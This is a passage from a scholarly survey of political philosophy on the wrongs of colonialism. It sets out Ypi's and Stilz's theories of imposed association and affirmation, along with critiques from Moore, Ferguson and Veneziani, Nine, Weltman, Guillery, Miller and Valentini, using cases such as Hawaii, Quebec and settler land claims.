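Ypi thinks the injustice of an imposed association can end without anyone undoing the conquest. For that to happen, the rules must come to reflect the will of the wronged group, and the conquest must no longer affect how the group fares. She thinks no injustice is now being committed in Guadeloupe and Martinique, because the inhabitants of these former French colonies are full citizens with representatives in both houses of the French parliament. But she thinks justice has not been restored in several African countries that are formally independent but still depend on France in almost all economic and political matters. Independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for ending the wrong.

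This gives Ypi an answer to the imaginary annexation of Libya that the argument from equal votes could not provide. France imposed the union, so it was wrong from the start, whatever rights the Libyans got afterwards. Ireland is harder, because its voters were well represented at Westminster by 1910 but still wanted their own parliament. The association plainly did not reflect the will of the Irish as a group, yet each Irish voter had as much influence as anyone else in the United Kingdom. Ypi does not say whether the will that matters is the group's or each voter's, and this ambiguity is the basis of Valentini's dilemma about whether individuals or groups suffer the wrong.

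A state might annex a neighbour ruled by a despot and give everyone there the equal say that the despot denied them. Ypi compares this to the case of a woman whose arranged marriage has turned out badly. Her husband drinks and bullies her. Her parents admit their mistake, end the marriage and force her into another with a richer, kinder and better-looking man. The new husband is better, but she still has no say in whom she marries, which was the original wrong. Annexing an unjust society likewise repeats a wrong that its people have already suffered.

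Ypi holds that even benign colonial rule is always a pro tanto wrong, because the ruled did not agree to it and good government does not change how it began. She treats the question of what to do separately. Such rule might sometimes be justified, because the gain in just institutions might outweigh the wrong of imposing them, or because a humanitarian intervention might be the best choice available. Even then, the rule would still be colonial in how its norms came about, and wrong in that respect.

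The verdict depends on the claim that having no say in a political association is like having no say in a marriage. Both determine whose decisions a person has to live with. But a wife's consent alone would have been enough. A people never consents unanimously, so even an association that most of its members welcome will include some who never agreed to it. Ypi calls consent an imperfect proxy for an agent's will and says she would accept a better one. On this account, colonial rule also closely resembles forcible annexation, and Renzo objects that the account gives no way to distinguish a colony from a case like Crimea.

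### Land as a wrong of its own

Indigenous people in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have long said that settlers took their land, and many regard this as the main wrong. Moore agrees that rule by outsiders was unjust, but faults Ypi and others for leaving out the taking of territory. Moore thinks this was a second injustice of comparable weight in settler colonies.

It is easy to explain why expulsion is wrong, because it destroys the work, friendships and plans that people have built around a place. But many indigenous groups remained on part of their land and still regard themselves as dispossessed, because so many settlers arrived that the groups lost control of how the land was used. Moore argues that they are right. A few newcomers would hardly have disturbed them, but it does not follow that a hundred thousand would not, just as it does not follow that all the runners in a race would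 win by running faster because one would. Herders and hunters cannot carry on among fenced farms, because as the farms spread they lose control of the rivers, camps and hunting grounds around which they organise their lives.

This explains why taking the land was wrong, which Ypi's account leaves out. If settlers had granted every Aboriginal Australian an equal vote in 1850, that would not have kept their hunting grounds open, because settlers were the majority. But *Separating the Wrong of Settlement from the Right to Exclude* (Guillery 2023) observes that Moore's view, which gives groups a right to control the places they occupy, leads her to defend fairly extensive powers for present-day states to keep immigrants out. Anyone who favours open borders will want another explanation of what the settlers did wrong.

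Moore admits that the taking of land is hard to put right, because the descendants of settlers know no other home and removing them would be another grave injustice. She suggests returning some public land, granting rights of use over land others now occupy, and offering compensation and apologies, but she does not think these measures amount to full redress. Ypi, by contrast, thinks that returning land matters if it helps a group overcome its unequal position, or if the group wants the land back, but not because the land was rightfully theirs. Her later paper *Structural Injustice and the Place of Attachment* argues against the view that members of indigenous groups have special claims to things because they are attached to them.

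### The case for prior ownership

Ferguson and Veneziani (2020), in *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs*, defend the simple answer that Ypi rejects, that colonisers took what belonged to others. They claim that colonial rule always involves this wrong, but not that the wrong is unique to it. They define an acquisition theory as one that specifies how people can come to own unowned land, how much they may hold, and how they may pass it on. A group, or individuals who hand some of their rights to a state, can acquire territory in this way without a government that meets any particular standard. Small communities in the Amazon that have no state and do not need one can therefore hold territorial rights, which a theory based on good government would deny them.

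An apologist who claims that colonisers violated no such rights would have to show that indigenous peoples never acquired the land, held too much of it, or gave it up in a fair exchange. Fair exchange is the least plausible of these defences. Dutch spice merchants took the Banda Islands in 1621 by killing or enslaving between 10,000 and 15,000 people, and elsewhere colonisers often obtained treaties by fraud or threats and then broke them.

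Ferguson and Veneziani reply that Grotius and Locke relied on bad tests of acquisition as well as bad information. If working land once made it yours for good, you could plough a vast estate, abandon it and still keep everyone else out, but if ownership required continuous use, you would lose the keepsakes in your attic. Recent theorists propose much less demanding tests. The American philosopher A. John Simmons argues that a group can acquire land by making it part of its purposeful activities, including hunting, fishing and seasonal migration. The least demanding test requires only that a group clearly signal its claim to the land, and armed resistance would have made that claim clear to colonists.

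That signal shows that someone claimed the land, but the colonists put up flags and fences too. The inhabitants' claim is better only because they were there first. Guillery doubts that arriving first can matter so much. Two groups may both build their plans around the same valley, and the latecomers may come to depend on it more. First come, first served is a useful convention among people who share it, but it is less clear why it should bind strangers who never agreed to it. A defender of acquisition could fairly answer that almost everyone accepts the rule in practice, including the colonial powers, who constantly appealed to it against one another.

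It is harder to show that indigenous peoples did not hold too much. Ferguson and Veneziani read the proviso as a limit on taking more than a fair share, not as a rule about need. If it were about need, Bob, a well-off man, could leave his house, sit on Alice's doorstep until he was hungry, and so acquire a right to part of her home. They argue that even on the strictest version of the proviso, which gives everyone an equal share of the world's resources, the colonisers were the ones with too much.

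One objection to Ferguson and Veneziani's conclusion is that the peoples of North America and Australia were few in number and probably had far more land per head than the British. To answer it, Ferguson and Veneziani have to measure shares by what people could do with their resources, as several egalitarian theorists propose, and not by area. Their second reply does not depend on the measure. Even a people that held too much would have owed the newcomers only the excess, and settlers took nearly everything. In 2000, reservations and tribal territories made up less than 3 per cent of the area of the United States.

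The theory explains the wrong done by settlers more easily than the wrong done by rulers who took little land. Ferguson and Veneziani answer that ownership of territory includes the right to govern it, so foreign rule violates that ownership even if every farmer keeps his farm. In one version of the theory, individuals own land and consent to a government. But Bengali farmers had not consented to the Mughal emperors either, so on this version the East India Company did them the same wrong as its predecessors. The case against the Company is clearer if a group owns the territory, but defenders of that version have to identify the group that held Bengal and show that it acquired the province fairly.

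### Needy settlers and refused offers

On Ypi's own account, residents must consent to an association but have no prior right to the territory. The consent requirement would let residents who refuse every offer keep all of the territory forever, however desperately people outside needed land. Ypi therefore makes an exception for newcomers who are destitute, unarmed and vulnerable, and lets them use land and resources that the residents can spare. These newcomers do not come to own what they use, and they may not found legitimate political institutions on it. They must keep seeking a fair association, and later arrivals may challenge their claims in turn. Settlers in the real colonies did not meet any of these conditions.

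Ferguson and Veneziani think the exception would permit colonialism. Wealthy settlers could set out to subjugate a country, outnumber its inhabitants, and burn their own ships and supplies on the beach. They would then be needy. If the inhabitants refused to associate with them, the exception would allow the settlers to take what they needed, which might be most of the country because there were so many of them. Ypi's account does not limit the exception to people who are needy through no fault of their own. Some needs also cannot be met provisionally, since food, for example, cannot be returned once it is eaten.

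The example is partly unfair to Ypi. Settlers who mean to subjugate the inhabitants are neither harmless nor vulnerable, and they have not offered equal terms, so the inhabitants do no wrong by refusing them. She could also add, without damaging the rest of her theory, that people may not create a need in order to exploit it. But honest settlers still pose a problem. If a large and truly destitute population lands in a thinly peopled country, Ypi's exception permits it to use a great deal of land against the residents' will, perhaps for generations. Ferguson and Veneziani prefer to leave the owners in control of the land and tax the benefits they draw from it to support people in need. This avoids the takeover but requires an institution that can collect the tax from one people and pay it to another.

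The disagreement is sharper when the settlers don't need the land. Suppose that such settlers arrive at the hunting grounds of a people that wants nothing to do with them. They make repeated fair offers, and the hunters refuse them all. The settlers then fence off a valley, farm it and govern only themselves. They harm nobody physically and leave the hunters' own government alone. It seems clear that the settlers have done wrong, but they have not formed an association with the hunters on unequal terms, which is what Ypi criticises.

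Ypi can reply that the settlers use the fence to enforce a rule against people who had no part in making it. She objects to settler colonialism because it enforces claims that one side has made alone. In effect, the settlers have begun to govern the hunters by telling them where they may no longer go.

But the hunters were also enforcing a claim that they had made alone, since they kept the settlers out of the valley and gave them no say. Ypi accepts this consequence. She says that residents who keep resources to themselves and outsiders who seize them both act wrongly, though perhaps not equally. On her account, the hunters may have done wrong first, because they turned down fair offers. She can therefore explain why the settlers should not have taken the valley, but not the hunters' complaint that it was theirs. Real cases were seldom this simple. Most indigenous peoples had excellent reasons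 to suspect bad faith, and Kant thought China and Japan were wise to shut out guests who had given them such reasons. Still, Ypi's theory gives a people that simply wishes to be left alone a weaker claim than most of us would.

### Obligations that were there already

Cara Nine, a political philosopher who works on territory, thinks that Ypi could close this gap without bringing in ownership. Weltman (2020) retells an example of hers in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*. Val and Adrien have agreed to turn a plot of land into a cinema. A newcomer arrives and, under Ypi's rules, has an equal say over the plot, so they can reopen the agreement and perhaps block the cinema. Val may then be unable to treat the newcomer as an equal without breaking her word to Adrien.

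The same thing can happen to a whole people. If established ways of using land count only as preferences, a fair negotiation weighs them against the preferences of new arrivals. Settlers who come in large enough numbers could then replace hunting with ploughing through a faultless procedure. Nine would therefore give weight to the obligations that residents already have to one another, many of which concern particular places. In her later book she extends the idea to river catchments and cities. Progressive Geographies' *Cara Nine, Sharing Territories* (2023) summarises her argument that people who live so closely together cannot meet their natural obligations to each other without common rules, and so need an authority over the area they share. Such areas can overlap the territories of other political units, so the authority Nine defends need not be exclusive.

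Weltman agrees that Ypi's account has the gap but thinks Nine's remedy has one too. Nine would say that it would be wrong for Germany to colonise Guatemala today because of the obligations among Guatemalans. But these obligations exist in their present form because Spain colonised Guatemala. If they have moral weight, past colonisation seems to have become legitimate.

Nine could say that the passage of time or some act of repair has made present-day Guatemala legitimate. Weltman doubts that this holds for every former colony. He adds that Nine has argued that an indigenous people's sovereignty does not lapse, so the descendants of settlers may have to share power with that people. In that case the descendants' obligations conflict with those of the original inhabitants, which is the kind of conflict her remedy was meant to prevent. Nine could instead say that only just associations have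 weight, but then societies that have not repaired their colonial past would have no defence of this kind against a new coloniser.

This reply seems too quick, because it makes the worth of people's obligations depend on the history of their state. If two farmers in Guatemala have promised to maintain an irrigation channel, they owe it to each other to do so, however Spain acquired the country. A German governor who forced them to break the promise would wrong them both. The farmers' obligations do not make the Spanish conquest legitimate, just as a child's claims on her parents do not justify the way they met.

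Settlers make promises too, and Nine's account cannot avoid this difficulty. After a few generations, their descendants have many interlocking obligations attached to the same rivers and fields as those of the people the settlers displaced. Her account explains why new settlers would do wrong, but it also strengthens the position of those already established. This may be the right result, since Moore also refuses to send the descendants away, but it means that prior obligations alone cannot determine who should have the land back.

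Weltman would rather leave the gap open. He thinks that if he were starving while others used their land to grow peonies, he would be justified in starting a potato farm on it. He also imagines Afghans who flee a famine and set up a farming commune in Colorado. Nine's argument seems to count this as settler colonialism, but Weltman thinks that Coloradans have plenty of land and would suffer no injustice. He concludes that colonisation is wrong only where it makes the world less just. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because the Afghans would live under the laws of Colorado and would govern at most themselves. One can welcome them without accepting that they might sometimes be entitled to govern the Coloradans.

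### Settlement without a right to exclude

Guillery argues that settlement can wrong even people who have no right to keep anyone out. His argument rests on what he calls orientation, the practical understanding that lets people find their way around their physical and social surroundings. They need to know how others will take what they do, where to find food and what a boundary means. They learn this from habits and institutions that stay fairly stable, and someone who loses too many of these at once can hardly act effectively. Guillery concludes that everyone has a limited right that others not overturn the practices they rely on, at least where the change would be large, wide-ranging and fast.

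Settlers can violate this right without conquering anyone. On the American Plains, white settlement drove away the buffalo on which the tribes' way of life depended. In Hawai'i, settlers made up 55 per cent of the population by 1890, eight years before the United States annexed the islands. Under their influence the kingdom divided the land into private holdings, and foreigners exploited the confusion to acquire much of it. The Hawaiian king formally made the change, and most surviving evidence comes from chiefs and settlers, so Guillery admits that he is partly guessing about how ordinary Hawaiians experienced it. But many of them petitioned the government about foreign ownership of land, which suggests that the change alarmed them.

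The right belongs to individuals and protects stability rather than control. It gives them no complaint against newcomers who adopt local ways or who arrive slowly enough for everyone to adjust. This appeals to people who think colonial settlement was wrong and immigration is not, but it also makes the right rather weak. Guillery says that other interests can outweigh it. Settlers who take a country valley by valley over two centuries might never violate it, even if the original inhabitants end up with as little as a sudden invasion would have left them. The settlers in the fenced valley would not violate it either if the hunters had other grounds nearby and could carry on much as before. Anyone who thinks those hunters have still lost something that was theirs needs a stronger right, like those that Moore or Ferguson and Veneziani defend.

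## Institutions the ruled cannot affirm as their own, from 2015

Stilz bases a people's claim to independence on its individual members' interest in living under institutions they can regard as partly their own work. In her view, colonised peoples had such a claim because they could not affirm the institutions their rulers imposed on them. People affirm an institution, in her sense, when they actually endorse taking part in it and have good reason to do so. She set out this "associative" theory in her 2015 essay on decolonisation and developed it in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019).

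Ypi objects to how colonial rule began, while Stilz asks what was wrong with letting it continue. She doubts that past conquest can answer this, because nearly every state has conquest in its history and nobody thinks we should undo all of it. The passage of time doesn't explain which conquests had to be undone either. Britain conquered Ireland and India long before the United States took its Southwest from Mexico in 1848, yet most people think it was the older conquests that had to end.

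### Citizens as makers of their state

People need a state that protects them as takers, but as makers they also need to be able to see it as something they are doing together. Stilz develops this second interest from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that freedom has an objective and a subjective side. People are objectively free when their institutions protect their basic rights. They are subjectively free only if they also experience their part in sustaining those institutions as an expression of themselves rather than as something an alien power forces them to do. A well-governed colony could make its subjects objectively free without making them subjectively free.

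Stilz argues that a state is the work of its citizens, even though officials run it and police enforce its laws, because officials could achieve little without ordinary people's cooperation. A person owns a house only because other people generally treat it as hers. Citizens also obey laws, pay taxes, vote and help the police, mostly without anyone forcing them. Stilz borrows the idea of a participatory intention from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Roughly, a person has one when she does something because she sees it as her part in what a group is doing together. Paying taxes, for instance, would make little sense to someone who expected nobody else to pay. When many people have such intentions, know that others have them too, and act in ways that fit together, they are acting jointly, even if they never meet.

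This kind of joint action does not require much knowledge or enthusiasm. Stilz says that she skips college-wide meetings at her university and could not name all the deans, but she would be upset if the university merged with another, even if her own job stayed the same. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel slighted if a dean overruled them to appoint the candidate she had wanted. A university is an easier case than a state, because people apply to join it and can resign. But the comparison shows that people can value a joint undertaking without controlling it or liking all its decisions.

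This account also explains why people might care which state governs them. If Argentina annexed Brazil, a tourist in Brazil could obey Argentine law instead and lose nothing, but a Brazilian who values what she and her fellow citizens have built would lose it, no matter how good Argentine law was. Some citizens lack this attachment, though. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a state to his dealings with a life insurance company, and someone with that attitude would lose nothing in a just annexation.

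Stilz has another argument that covers people like Einstein. A government that its subjects will not support has to rely on force, and the resulting repression and unrest harm everyone, including those who prefer rule by the metropole. This gives a Libyan who trusts Paris more than Tripoli some reason to accept her neighbours' decision to stay independent. Her reason is weaker than theirs because she gains a more peaceful country without regarding it as her own.

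### What counts as affirmation

On this theory, a state has the right to rule a population if it meets two conditions. It must be minimally just, meaning it protects everyone's security, subsistence and ability to form and express political opinions. Its citizens must also, by and large, actually affirm their political cooperation. That does not require each person's consent. Stilz thinks everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state, because without one people's rights would be uncertain and nobody could enforce them impartially. An anarchist who rejects every state therefore cannot veto the one she lives in. Socialists scattered across a country cannot claim a state of their own, since a legal system has to cover a continuous area.

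Minimal justice also guarantees that the affirmation is genuine. Stilz gives no weight to support obtained through fear or indoctrination, and presumably she would say the same of support produced by persuasive AI. People need freedom of conscience, speech and association before anyone can trust that their endorsement is sincere. They do not strictly need a vote. Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that a people could freely defer to a monarch it considers wise, provided it has some way to withdraw its support, such as a procedure for amending the constitution.

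This condition causes difficulty where a people has just escaped a dictatorship. In the same essay, Stilz imagines that the United States annexed its zone of occupied Germany in 1945, after a referendum in which American votes outnumbered German ones. She thinks this would have been illegitimate. But the Germans had spent twelve years under a regime that murdered its opponents, so by her own standard their support for their state did not count as affirmation. Annexation would therefore have prevented a shared project they could have built, rather than destroying an existing one of the kind she values. Stilz can condemn it on that ground, but the wrong then depends on a prediction about which institutions people would come to support.

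### Hawaii and the vote for statehood

People can also come to affirm institutions that began with a conquest, and Stilz thinks this ends their claim to independence. Her example is Hawaii, where American plantation owners overthrew the monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later. She grants that there was then a case for restoring the monarchy, and a nationalist movement made that case in the early 1900s. But the planters lost their political power, discrimination against Hawaiians gradually declined, and by her account 93 per cent of the population voted for statehood in 1954.

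The vote actually took place in June 1959. About 94 per cent of voters were in favour, roughly 133,000 to 8,000. These corrections make little difference to Stilz's argument, but the options on the ballot matter a great deal. The main question was whether Hawaii should immediately become a state, and two others concerned the new state's boundaries and the terms of its admission. Rejecting statehood meant remaining a territory, with a governor appointed by the American president and a non-voting delegate in Congress. The ballot did not offer independence or free association with the United States, so someone who wanted the kingdom back still had a good reason to vote yes.

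Native Hawaiian critics object to the electorate as well as the question. Voters were American citizens living in the islands, whatever their origins, and by then fewer than one resident in five was Native Hawaiian. As in Stilz's imaginary referendum in France and Libya, newcomers could outvote the people whose country it had been. The only precinct to reject statehood was the island of Niihau, where almost everyone was Native Hawaiian. The critics can also point to the petitions against annexation that more than 21,000 people signed in 1897. In 1993, when Congress apologised for the overthrow, it acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claim to sovereignty, either through their monarchy or in a referendum. Some advocates of Hawaiian sovereignty go further and argue that the United States never lawfully acquired the islands, so the kingdom is still under occupation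 and no vote held by the occupier could change that.

The result is still some evidence of what Native Hawaiians wanted. Since fewer than 6 per cent of voters were opposed, most Native Hawaiians who voted must have chosen statehood, unless they made up a much smaller share of voters than of residents. But they could have preferred statehood to being a territory without affirming the union.

Stilz could accept most of these criticisms without giving up her theory. She wants evidence from a series of high-turnout votes, and a single ballot without the option of leaving falls well short of that. She also thinks a state should grant self-government to an Indigenous people that remains alienated from it, even if the majority is content. Native Hawaiians who feel alienated would have a claim that a vote of all the islands' residents could not cancel. They would find it harder to meet her requirement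 that claimants be able to organise a territory of their own, because they live among the newcomers' descendants on almost every island, a result of the history they are complaining about.

### Why alienation alone gives a weaker claim

By the time colonial powers reformed, they usually had a long record of abuse. Stilz compares their subjects to the wife of a former alcoholic. He is now sober, loving and sorry for what he did, but she could still reasonably want to leave. Stilz thinks that the Irish, the Algerians and the Indigenous peoples of the United States had similar reasons not to identify with governments that had begun to treat them better. A people with such a history has a strong claim to its own institutions if its alienation has lasted and it can set up a minimally just government.

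Stilz holds that Scotland and Quebec have no comparable history of oppression, but both have large separatist movements, partly because many people there are repeatedly outvoted on how to organise political life. She accepts that her theory gives these minorities a claim to self-determination too. She compares them to a man who has always got on well with his family but no longer shares its aims. If his estrangement is real and lasting, it may be best to let him go, provided the separation does not burden the others too much. She argues that anyone who strongly supports decolonisation has reason to support self-determination for these minorities as well.

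A people that is merely alienated has a weaker claim than one that also suffers injustice and has no vote. It has only one interest to weigh against the problems a new border creates, such as disruption to other people's plans and the risk of conflict. A state with a history of abuse, however, is arguably in a poor position to complain about these problems, because its own conduct helped to cause the alienation.

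In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Stilz applies this to secession. She argues that a region often has a moral right to secede, even if it has suffered no injustice, when nearly everyone there wants to leave, both resulting states would be viable and there is no danger of war. If only a bare majority wants to leave, she thinks a federal arrangement is usually fairer to both sides. Before negotiations over secession, she would require high turnout and either a supermajority or repeated majorities. Neither Scotland nor Quebec has met this standard. Quebec narrowly rejected independence in 1995, and Scotland rejected it by 55 per cent to 45 in 2014.

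Quebec also shows how one such claim can lead to another. A few days before Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own, and about 96 per cent voted against being taken out of Canada. If Quebec had become independent, the Cree would have been alienated from it, and they had their own territory and institutions and had long been colonised. By Stilz's reasoning, they would have had a stronger claim against Quebec than Quebec had against Canada.

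### Nationalism or free choice

The Oxford political theorist David Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* (2016), argues that Stilz's theory turns into one of two views she wants to avoid. The first is voluntarism, on which people may choose the state they belong to. Stilz draws on Kant, who allowed individuals to force one another into a common state. She holds that people must obey some reasonably just government, but that it need not be their current one if another would serve everyone's freedom equally well. Miller replies that any geographically concentrated group could then claim a state simply because it wanted one, and that this would probably lead to fragmentation.

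Stilz limits the fragmentation in several ways. A group must be able to run a territory justly, borders should not change for trivial reasons, and the danger of civil war or persecution can override even a good claim. But these limits concern whether changing a border is feasible and how much harm it would do. Miller is right about the principle, since Stilz does treat a group's settled unwillingness to take part in a state as a reason to redraw the border, whatever the group's reasons for it.

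Miller's second charge is that only national identity can explain why some groups are alienated and others are not. Stilz attributes this difference to distinctive political priorities. Miller doubts that Norwegians and Swedes differed much in their political values when they separated in 1905, and cites research showing that Scottish political values are close to those of northern England. He argues that the Irish had seats at Westminster but wanted their own government because they shared an Irish and explicitly anti-British identity. Such identities usually involve language, history, symbols and sometimes religion. He concludes that a democratic theory of self-determination must make some room for nations, if only because people who share an identity are more likely to trust one another and their institutions.

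Stilz replies that willing political cooperation, not a common culture, makes a group a people. Belgium, India and Canada can therefore each be one people while containing several nations. She admits that this view comes close to a purely civic nationalism. She also thinks that many cultural minorities are alienated because their states treat the majority's culture as official, and that more neutral states could win them over.

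Stilz's theory does differ from the kind of nationalism she rejects, on which every cultural nation has some claim to its own political unit. If a minority with its own language is content within a larger state, the nationalist view gives it a claim to independence that it chooses not to press, while Stilz's view gives it no such claim. Miller may well be right about why the Irish were alienated, but the cause of their alienation need not be what entitled them to leave. Similarly, someone may end a marriage because of a religious conversion, but people without religious reasons are also free to end theirs.

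### States with imperial origins

Adom Getachew, a political theorist who studies anticolonial thought, is more concerned with the system of states that empire left behind. In *The State's Imperial Shadows* (2021), she asks how the case for territorial sovereignty changes once we focus on the imperial origins of today's states. She examines the claims that Indigenous communities hold across generations and the claims that people in former colonies may have outside their own borders. In discussing these claims, she cites criticism of the CFA franc, which France created for its African colonies in 1945 and which many of them kept after independence. She also discusses the legal scholar E. Tendayi Achiume's defence of migration to former colonial powers as a form of decolonisation.

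Both kinds of claim are awkward for a theory on which legitimacy depends on whether people now affirm their institutions. Citizens of Senegal may wholeheartedly affirm their own constitution and still object that their currency depends on decisions made abroad. A separate state would not remedy this, because they already have one. In a settler society, the majority may sincerely affirm the state, but it is a majority only because settlers arrived in large numbers and took the land. If its support is enough to make the state legitimate, colonisers can make their own rule legitimate by settling enough of their people in the country.

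In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), Stilz answers that her book can support remedial claims to land in settler societies and other duties of reparation. The book defends a right of occupancy, which entitles people to live in and use the places around which they have built their lives, and to return if someone removes them. Settlers who drove people off their land therefore wronged them, and this wrong does not depend on affirmation. But the right does not require an unbroken history of rightful ownership, so the settlers' descendants now have it too. Duties of reparation may answer the complaint that former colonial powers have left debts unpaid, but they do not explain why the approval of a majority that colonisation produced should count towards a state's right to rule. Stilz's survey of the field, *Territory and Self-Determination* (2024), lists the repair of imperial and colonial legacies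 among the problems needing further work.

### Benign rule and contented subjects

Stilz objects to benign colonial rule over an unwilling people even if it protects everyone's basic rights, because the people do not regard the institutions they live under as their own and have a pro tanto claim to different ones. But if one part of society would set up a repressive regime over another once the colonisers left, Stilz thinks minimal justice takes priority, because nobody could freely affirm such a regime and independence would not bring self-determination. Foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate until the people can sustain just institutions. De Schutter, in a review of *Territorial Sovereignty* (2021), quotes a similar passage from the book, where Stilz says the requirement to respect self-determination "is not absolute".

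This resembles Mill's exemption for peoples he considered unready, and it conflicts with the UN General Assembly's declaration that unreadiness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Stilz adds safeguards that Mill did not. The colonial power may not judge whether its own subjects are ready. An impartial international institution should do that and, ideally, run the transitional government, aiming to make the people independent as quickly as possible. If past exploitation left them unable to govern themselves justly, the former coloniser may owe them material help. The closest historical precedent, the League of Nations' mandate system, gives little reason for confidence in such arrangements, though Stilz could fairly say that the commission supervising it was not impartial.

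Stilz's theory offers weaker grounds for objecting to a benign colonial government whose subjects are content. In a footnote, she accepts that if most people shared Einstein's attitude to the state, the objections to continued imperial rule would be much weaker, at least once the regime had become more just and democratic. But she expects that most citizens would protest strongly against even a benevolent annexation. That is plausible for a people losing its independence, but some long-standing dependencies do not want to leave. In 1995 Bermudians voted against independence by almost three to one, and Bermuda remains a British territory on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories. If they voted freely, Stilz has little reason to think that Britain wrongs them by staying.

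Many people would accept that verdict, because the Bermudians had a real chance to leave. It is harder to accept if a benign foreign government allows free speech but never holds a vote on whether it should stay, and the people come to support it anyway. Ypi can still say that the rulers imposed the association. Stilz can say that a vote would have been better evidence of what the people wanted, but if their support is genuine, they do seem to affirm their institutions. De Schutter similarly argues that Stilz's case against a world state would disappear if people came to want one.

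Stilz's reply to another critic, the philosopher Michael Blake, shows why she cannot easily avoid this. Blake thinks she treats people's actual wishes inconsistently. Stilz replies that she gives weight only to the wishes of people who cooperate in sustaining political institutions, because they have a claim against alien rule. Immigrants seldom threaten to rule the people they join, so she sees no inconsistency in treating annexation differently from immigration. But on her theory, rule is alien because the ruled do not accept it, not because the rulers are foreign, so colonial rule is not wrong in itself. A colonial power that governed justly could remove her objection either by leaving or by winning its subjects' free support.

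## The denial that colonial rule is wrong in itself, 2015 to 2024

If Stilz is right, foreign rulers who govern justly and win their subjects' free support do not wrong them by staying. Valentini and Weltman are more sceptical. Valentini argues that colonial rule involves no distinctive wrong in how it comes about or operates, and Weltman argues that only its effects ever make it wrong. Neither thinks this excuses any real empire.

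Valentini was answering Ypi, who holds that colonial rule always involves a procedural wrong, meaning a wrong in how the parties reach decisions, regardless of the results. Two hypothetical examples show the appeal of this idea. In the first, Sweden peacefully takes over Canada without asking the Canadians, who keep their rights and have an equal say in the new union. In the second, a slave has freely agreed to serve a kind master and is no worse off for it, but the master still makes the decisions.

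It is hard to say whom Sweden has wronged, because "Canada" can mean either some forty million individuals or the state that signs treaties on their behalf. Valentini argues that Ypi moves between these two meanings, and that Ypi's account fails on either one.

### Consent, equal power and the will of the ruled

Valentini rejects the claim that Sweden wrongs individuals simply by controlling them without their consent, because such control is often fine. A police officer who orders an attacker to stop or face arrest does not need the attacker's agreement. Requiring consent only for lasting arrangements does not help, because the police do no wrong when they enforce fair laws year after year against a man who would agree only to an association that let him drive at any speed, take what he liked and injure whomever he liked. And if the lack of consent made Spanish rule in the Americas wrong,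 Spain's present government commits the same wrong against most Spaniards, who never consented to it either.

Valentini points out that this makes Ypi more demanding than the followers of Locke best known for insisting on consent. Simmons, for example, accepts that a state may coerce people without their consent where they could not otherwise meet their moral duties, though he thinks such cases almost never arise. Ypi, following Kant, thinks such cases are the norm but still requires consent.

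The police example leaves out whether the officer's state has any business policing the driver. If a Swedish officer stopped a speeding driver in Toronto, the driver could hardly complain that he had never agreed to the speed limit, but he could ask what business it was of Sweden's. Valentini has shown that the problem is not the lack of the driver's individual consent, but the officer may still lack something else he needs to make the stop.

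One of Ypi's other ways to tell an ordinary state from a colony is that the state's citizens have an equal capacity to change the laws. Valentini objects that no democracy meets this standard, since the American president can do far more to change the law than an ordinary voter. Ypi answers that any citizen may run for president, but Valentini replies that not everyone has the charisma or education to compete. Comparing only ordinary citizens with one another does not solve the problem, because, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked, the subjects of a totalitarian dictatorship also have equal political power, since none of them has any.

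These objections are fairly weak. Ypi could ask only for rough equality, and a shy voter and a president are far closer to equal than a Congolese villager and one of Leopold's officials were. The Sweden example is a stronger objection. If equality means equal legal status and an equal vote, the standard is clear and nearly every real colony fails it. But the Canadians in the example have both, so equality cannot explain what was wrong with taking them over.

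The view that rule is acceptable when it follows the will of the ruled, whether or not they consented to it, faces two objections. First, many people would object to slavery even if a kind master were very good at guessing what his slave wanted and let him do it. Second, no government can follow everyone's will where people disagree. Valentini grants that Britain might have wronged the Scots, perhaps even in a colonial way, if it had refused them the 2014 referendum. But whichever side won, some people in Scotland were going to live under laws they opposed.

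A weaker requirement is only that people endorse their membership and value deciding together, even when they lose. But then, if even a few Swedish anarchists rejected membership in Sweden, the Swedish government would be committing a colonial wrong at home. Stilz avoids this result because she thinks everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state. Ypi cannot give the same answer because she thinks imposing even fair terms on people who reject them is wrong.

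### When the victim is the group

If the relevant will belongs to the group as an agent, an anarchist cannot veto the state. On this view, Sweden wrongs Canada by overriding a decision that Canada was entitled to make through its institutions. But a tyranny is also a group agent, and its officials may refuse a takeover that its subjects would welcome. A normative individualist gives that refusal no weight.

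The obvious remedy is to protect only groups that treat their own members as equals. Valentini argues that if this means a group must follow the will of every member, no group qualifies, and Sweden may take over Canada. If a group need only be reasonably just, Canada qualifies and Sweden would wrong it. She leaves the standard of reasonable justice open, so that readers can supply their own. But whatever the standard, some societies will fall short, and taking them over would not involve this wrong, which contradicts Ypi's claim that colonial rule is always wrong.

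Ypi replies that people who have no voice in their own unjust society should not be forced into another, even a better one. Valentini thinks this reply shifts the argument back to individuals, which again raises the problem that hardly anyone consents to any state.

### No such wrong, or almost never

Valentini's conclusion depends on how groups serve their members. If a group matters only because it secures just relations among its members, nothing of moral importance is lost when an equally just government replaces it. On that view, the procedural wrong in real colonies was denying individuals equal status, and a government that treats some of its own citizens as inferiors commits the same wrong.

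This denial is narrower than it seems. If colonial rule means rule over a people that remains subordinate, every colonial government imposed on an unwilling people denies them equal status, and colonial rule may well be wrong in itself. But that wrong is not distinctive to colonialism, and the Swedish takeover does not involve it because the Canadians become equals. Moore (2016) describes Valentini's view as the claim that colonialism was "only contingently unjust", which is accurate if colonialism includes takeovers that end in equal citizenship.

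The alternative is that groups also serve other interests of their members. One candidate is the interest Stilz identifies in living under institutions that people can regard as their own. Valentini suggests an interest in not being treated in ways that count as disrespectful where one lives. In Japan, handing someone a cash tip is rude because people there accept a rule against it. Fellows of an Oxford or Cambridge college accept that the decisions of its governing body bind them, so ignoring those decisions is disrespectful to them. Breaking such a rule is at least a pro tanto wrong, provided the rule is compatible with reasonable justice.

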